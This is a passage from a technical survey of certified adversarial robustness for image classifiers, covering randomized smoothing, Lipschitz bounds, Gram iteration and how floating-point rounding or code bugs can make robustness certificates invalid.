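No single noise level suits every radius, because low noise limits the largest radius that can be certified and high noise makes images harder to recognise. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) lets the noise level σ vary between images, and proves that the usual certificate remains valid if σ is constant within the certified ball. One smoothed network selects σ for the image and certifies a radius within which this σ stays the same. A second smoothed network then classifies the image with that σ and certifies a radius for the class. The final radius is the smaller of these two. The error probabilities of the two stages add up, so each stage is allowed half of the total α.

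On CIFAR-10, this gave relative improvements in certified accuracy of 15.6%, 20.0% and 15.7% at radii 0.5, 0.75 and 1, compared with earlier methods that adapt the noise. Predictions took about 60% more computation than with standard smoothing.

The best way to train the base classifier also depends on the radius. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) reports that a method that used adversarial training and no denoiser did best on CIFAR-10 below a radius of 0.5. At larger radii, methods without denoisers lost accuracy faster than methods with them.

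#### Certified accuracy compared with LipNeXt

Smoothing is well ahead on ImageNet. *Certified vs. Empirical Adversarial Robustness via Hybrid Convolutions with Attention Stochasticity* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 32.7% at radius 1.5 for its smoothing method, HyCAS. Because CRA never rises with the radius, the same classifier must certify at least 32.7% at radius 1, where LipNeXt certifies 22.4%. The best smoothing method therefore leads by at least 10 points, apart from sampling error, which would be about 1.5 points if the test used 1,000 images. HyCAS also has a clean accuracy of up to 72.3%, compared with 41.0% for LipNeXt's radius-1 network.

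The published CIFAR-10 results for HyCAS and LipNeXt are at different radii. HyCAS certifies 44.3% at radius 0.75. The largest radius reported for LipNeXt is 108/255, or 0.42, where its CRA with generated images is 55.8%. That CRA falls by about 13 points between 72/255 and 108/255. At that rate, it would be about 26% at 0.75, though a LipNeXt trained for the larger radius would probably do better.

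The ImageNet result also shows that a Lipschitz constant of 1 allows a much higher CRA on ImageNet than LipNeXt reaches, because smoothing's score for each class, σΦ⁻¹(p), has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The difficulty is finding a function like this that a network can compute in a single pass. Massena and colleagues cite theoretical work suggesting that smoothing's radii get worse in high dimensions, but smoothing still leads on ImageNet.

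### The gap to accuracy under attack

Networks trained to resist attacks but not certified appear far more robust than certified ones. *VanillaBench* (2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network with 95.5% clean accuracy and 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at a Euclidean distance of 0.5. LipNeXt's CRA is 55.8% at 0.42 and cannot be higher at 0.5, so the gap is at least 31 points.

LipNeXt may be more robust than its certificates show, which would explain part of this gap. But for the network by Li and colleagues described earlier, CRA and accuracy under attack differed by only about 6 points at 36/255. If LipNeXt's certificates are similarly tight, most of the gap is a real difference in robustness. A stronger attack on the uncertified network could still shrink it.

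On ImageNet, the best-known attack results use a per-pixel limit. *VanillaBench* lists a network with an accuracy of 62.1% at 4/255. At 224 × 224 pixels, a change within this limit can have a Euclidean length of up to 6.1, about six times LipNeXt's larger radius of 1. But that radius also allows changes that the per-pixel limit forbids, so the difference between 62.1% and LipNeXt's 22.4% isn't meaningful.

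The gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack is also large for per-pixel distance. On CIFAR-10, *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reports a certified accuracy of 65.1% at a limit of 2/255 and 35.8% at 8/255. In the same comparison, SortNet, a network with constant 1 for per-pixel distance, reaches 56.9% at 2/255. The best accuracy under attack at 8/255 is about 74%, more than twice the certified 35.8%.

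The uncertified networks were also trained with far more data and computation. Brau and colleagues report that the network that reached 74% was trained on 300 million generated images, 75 times as many as BRONet used on CIFAR-10, and that its training took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. According to a scaling law fitted to such networks, accuracy under attack levels off at around 90%, and reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations.

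## When a computed certificate is wrong

The formula r = m/(√2 · L) is proved for real numbers. It requires the exact margin m, an L at least as large as the true Lipschitz constant, and a deployed network that computes exactly the function in the theorem. A program that computes the radius can violate any of these conditions, because it estimates L with an algorithm that stops after a limited number of steps, rounds almost every result, and may contain bugs. Leino and colleagues count the deterministic guarantee as an advantage over randomised smoothing, whose certificates have a small chance of being wrong, but that advantage depends on the program being correct.

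### Norms estimated from below

Power iteration approaches a spectral norm from below, so stopping early underestimates the norm, and the errors multiply across layers. If a network has 20 layers and each norm is underestimated by 2%, the computed product bound is 0.98²⁰, or about 0.67, times the true one, and every reported radius is about 1.5 times the valid radius. An image with a valid radius of 0.10 then gets a reported radius of 0.15 and counts as certified at 36/255 (about 0.14), although nobody has proved it robust at that radius. With 100 such layers, the reported radii would be about 7.5 times the valid ones.

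An inflated radius can still be valid, because the product bound usually overestimates the true constant. But this overestimate is small in networks trained for certification. GloRo's CIFAR-10 network had a product bound of 15.8, and the steepest slope found in it was 11.0. An underestimate as large as the one in the example would lower the bound to 10.5, below a slope the network actually has.

Power iteration can be slow to converge. Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration*, ran it on 100 random matrices with 2,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and full convergence took between 90 and 5,000 rounds. On one layer of a trained ResNet18, an earlier method based on power iteration gave an upper bound of 2.03, which is too low because the layer's norm is at least 2.05. The estimate can also appear to settle before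 it has converged. If the starting vector has almost no component along the direction that the matrix stretches most, the estimate can stay near the second-largest singular value for many rounds.

### Gram iteration

Delattre and colleagues' alternative, Gram iteration, approaches the norm from above. It starts with W₀ = W and repeats

W_{k+1} = W_kᵀ · W_k.

Each step squares all the singular values, so the spectral norm of W_k is ‖W‖ to the power 2^k. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, because its square adds up all the squared singular values and not only the largest. Therefore

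‖W‖ ≤ ‖W_k‖_F^(1/2^k)

after any number of steps. The repeated squaring makes the largest singular value dominate the sum, so the bound tightens quickly. For singular values of 3 and 2, it starts at 3.61 and falls to 3.14, 3.014 and 3.0003 in three steps. Power iteration, in the earlier example with the same values, rose from 2.55 to 2.99.

The bound is loosest when all the singular values are equal, but even then, 12 steps bring it to within 0.09% of the norm for a matrix with 1,000 of them. Over 20 layers, the error compounds to at most 1.7%. Stopping early makes the certified radii slightly too small, so it loses some certificates but creates no false ones.

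Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large for a computer. Twelve steps turn a norm of 3 into 3⁴⁰⁹⁶, which has almost 2,000 digits. Programs therefore divide the matrix by its Frobenius norm at every step and undo the divisions at the end. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (2024) stresses that the result is an upper bound only if the program undoes the divisions. It also proves that the method converges with any matrix norm in place of the Frobenius norm.

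Gram iteration has to store and multiply whole matrices, while power iteration only multiplies a matrix by a vector. Gram iteration was still faster for the same precision in Delattre and colleagues' tests, because it always converged in fewer than 15 steps. For a convolution that wraps around at the edges, they apply Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency and take the largest result.

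With zero padding, the wrap-around norm has to be computed on a grid slightly larger than the image to give a valid bound. On a row of three pixels, the kernel (−1, 2, −1) has norm 3 with wrap-around but 3.41 with zero padding, so the wrap-around norm is too small. Computing the wrap-around norm on four pixels gives 4, which is a valid bound for the zero-padded row of three.

### A formally verified certifier

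*A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) presents a certifier written in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. The paper also reports that the reference code for GloRo, the training method with an "abstain" class, could issue false certificates. One bug made the computed norms too small for layers with very small weights. Another made the code certify, at every radius, any input whose class scores were all equal, although such an input lies on a decision boundary. Rounding could also turn a very small Lipschitz constant into zero.

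To demonstrate the first bug, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then altered its weights without meaningfully changing its true constant. GloRo's code reported a CRA of 98.42% at radius 1.58. They found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the certified test images, so the network's robust accuracy was at most about 13%. The best valid CRA described earlier for this radius was 63.4%. Anyone who publishes a network could use such a bug to claim robustness the network doesn't have.

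Their own certifier uses the rows of the last layer, as described earlier, to get a separate Lipschitz constant for each pair of classes. It computes these constants once per network and compares each output's margins with them. Dafny checked the proofs that the constants are upper bounds and that an output which passes the comparison is robust. The proofs assume a few standard facts, such as that the spectral norm never exceeds the Frobenius norm.

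The program uses exact fractions instead of rounded decimals. To keep the numerators and denominators from growing without limit, it truncates the matrix entries after 16 decimal places at each Gram step and adds a bound on the norm of the discarded part. It computes square roots by Heron's method, which replaces a guess r for √x with the average of r and x/r. That average is never below √x, so every computed square root is an upper bound on the true one.

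The verified certifier gave almost the same results as GloRo's code on three networks trained with GloRo:

| Dataset | Radius | Clean accuracy | CRA, GloRo's code | CRA, verified | Time to compute the constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.4% | 95.41% | 95.40% | 17 minutes |
| Fashion MNIST (small images of clothing) | 0.25 | 89.1% | 79.57% | 79.54% | 20 minutes |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 57.7% | 36.17% | 35.95% | 19 hours |

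The bugs therefore made little difference for these normally trained networks. Tobler and colleagues consider GloRo's code good enough for training but recommend a verified certifier for safety-critical use.

Once the constants are available, certifying an output takes about 8 milliseconds. The larger drawback is that the verified certifier handles only dense ReLU networks without biases. More advanced networks have a reported CRA of 78.1% on CIFAR-10 at the same radius, more than twice what the dense network reached.

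### Rounding in the certifier

Most certifiers use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds numbers to a fixed number of significant digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, showed that this rounding can make a computed radius larger than the true one, and found adversarial examples at distances between the two. This happened even for linear classifiers, whose radius has an exact formula.

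Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius is unreliable because the rounding error depends on the number of input values and operations. Jin and colleagues could still defeat some certificates after subtracting 0.1. They recommend interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a lower and an upper limit, rounding the lower limit down and the upper limit up. The lower limit of the radius is then safe to report. Exact fractions, which the verified certifier uses, also avoid rounding error.

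### Rounding in the deployed network

Neither remedy covers rounding in the network itself. Tobler and colleagues' proofs apply to a network that computes with real numbers, but the deployed network uses floating point. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that this difference can invalidate a certificate that is correct in exact arithmetic.

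A network that rounds is not a Lipschitz function, because its output changes in jumps. Rounding to the nearest whole number, for example, sends 0.499 to 0 and 0.501 to 1, which stretches a distance of 0.002 by a factor of 500. This factor grows without limit as the two inputs approach 0.5 from opposite sides. Strictly speaking, some constant exists because a computer can represent only finitely many inputs, but it is far too large to use. Increasing L slightly therefore can't account for the rounding.

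Murray tested whether the product bound is loose enough to absorb these errors, running Tobler and colleagues' three networks with 32-bit numbers, which have about seven significant digits. All three produced false certificates, but only for inputs constructed to lie extremely close to a decision boundary, and at radii between 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the usual radii of 0.141 to 0.3, an attack on every certified test image found no false certificate. The attack could have missed some, but rounding errors in these networks are tiny compared with the slack in most certificates.

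An attacker can deliberately choose weights that make certificates wrong. Murray altered the MNIST network to make its rounding errors about a million times larger without changing its Lipschitz constants, and its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. The verified certifier certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3, and the attack found a nearby image with a different predicted class for 24 of them. For similarly altered networks, it disproved 204 certificates on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). A user who downloads such a network can't detect the problem from its accuracy or its certificates.

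### Bounding the deviation

Murray's correction keeps the Lipschitz constant of the exact network and separately bounds how far rounding can move the scores. To compare the deployed network at an image x with the deployed network at a nearby image x′, the argument takes three steps:

1. From the rounded scores at x to the exact scores at x, which can reduce the lead over class j by at most E₁.
2. From the exact scores at x to the exact scores at x′, which can reduce it by at most K_j · ε, where K_j is the Lipschitz constant of that lead.
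3. From the exact scores at x′ to the rounded scores at x′, which can reduce it by at most E₂.

The image is certified at ε if, for every rival class j,

F_y − F_j > K_j · ε + E₁ + E₂.

E₂ has to hold for every x′ in the ball, so it can't come from a measurement at one point. Murray derives both terms by bounding the error layer by layer. Let D_i be a bound on the distance between the rounded and exact outputs of layer i. For a layer with n inputs and no biases, leaving out terms that are negligible at 32 bits,

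D_i ≈ ‖W_i‖ · D_{i−1} + n · u · ‖|W_i|‖ · r_{i−1}.

Here u is the largest relative error of one rounding (2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers), r_{i−1} bounds the length of the layer's input, and |W_i| is W_i with each entry replaced by its absolute value. The first term is the old error after the layer has stretched it, and the second is the new error. Rounding errors are multiplied by the same norms that appear in the product bound, so if every norm is 1, the errors from different layers add up. The new error can still be large, because taking absolute values can raise the norm of an n × n orthogonal matrix from 1 to as much as √n. The method also checks that no value overflows the number format, since the error formula would then fail.

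The deviation bound can be far larger than the actual error. To tighten it before deployment, one can also run the network with 64-bit numbers, measure how much the two runs differ at x, and add the much smaller error bound for the 64-bit run. The 64-bit run also gives better estimates of the lengths r. The table shows CRA for 32-bit networks with and without these measurements. HIGGS contains particle-physics measurements, and the two EMNIST datasets contain handwritten characters.

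| Dataset | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | Rounding included, with measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| HIGGS | 62.7% | 59.1% | 62.0% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.4% | 74.5% | 75.0% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers as the CIFAR-10 network but loses less than one point, so network size doesn't explain the large loss on CIFAR-10. Rounding errors grow with the length of the input, while the certificate only has to cover perturbations up to size ε. The input is about 207 times as long as ε for CIFAR-10 and about 35 times as long for this EMNIST dataset.

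The corrected check rejected every false certificate Murray had found, and certified nothing at the usual radii on the deceptive networks. Murray runs Gram iteration in 64-bit arithmetic with a bound on its rounding error, which cuts the norm computation for CIFAR-10 from many hours to 19.5 seconds. Checking each image then takes 2 to 16 milliseconds. The proofs are machine-checked, but the Python program that applies them is not, so a bug there could still produce a false certificate.

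### Networks in low precision

With 16-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates at radii between 0.0004 and 0.009, thousands of times larger than at 32 bits but still well below 36/255. The corrected check certified no images in this format, but that doesn't prove the networks are fragile. The bound assumes that rounding errors add up in the worst possible way, and it stops being useful once n · u reaches about 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, so n · u is 1.5 in the 16-bit format tested.

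LipNeXt trains in bfloat16, an even coarser 16-bit format with u = 2⁻⁸. At a width of 4,096, n · u is 16. But training in low precision doesn't invalidate a certificate, which depends only on the finished weights and how the deployed network runs. Bfloat16 weights convert exactly to 32-bit numbers, and running the network in 32-bit precision lowers n · u to 0.00024.

The finished matrices must also have the norms the certificate assumes. Hu and colleagues take LipNeXt's Lipschitz constant to be 1, which requires exactly orthogonal matrices. A 32-block network multiplies by 96 such matrices, three per block. If each norm were 0.1% above one, the product bound would be 1.10, and the reported radii would be 10% larger than that bound supports. Gram iteration on the finished weights can bound the actual excess.

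Murray's analysis would need extending before it could certify LipNeXt. It covers the absolute values in β-Abs, which involve no rounding, but not the square roots in the final pooling layer. It also doesn't model processors that multiply 16-bit numbers and add the products in 32 bits. Murray expects that modeling this more accurate addition would allow certification at lower precision.
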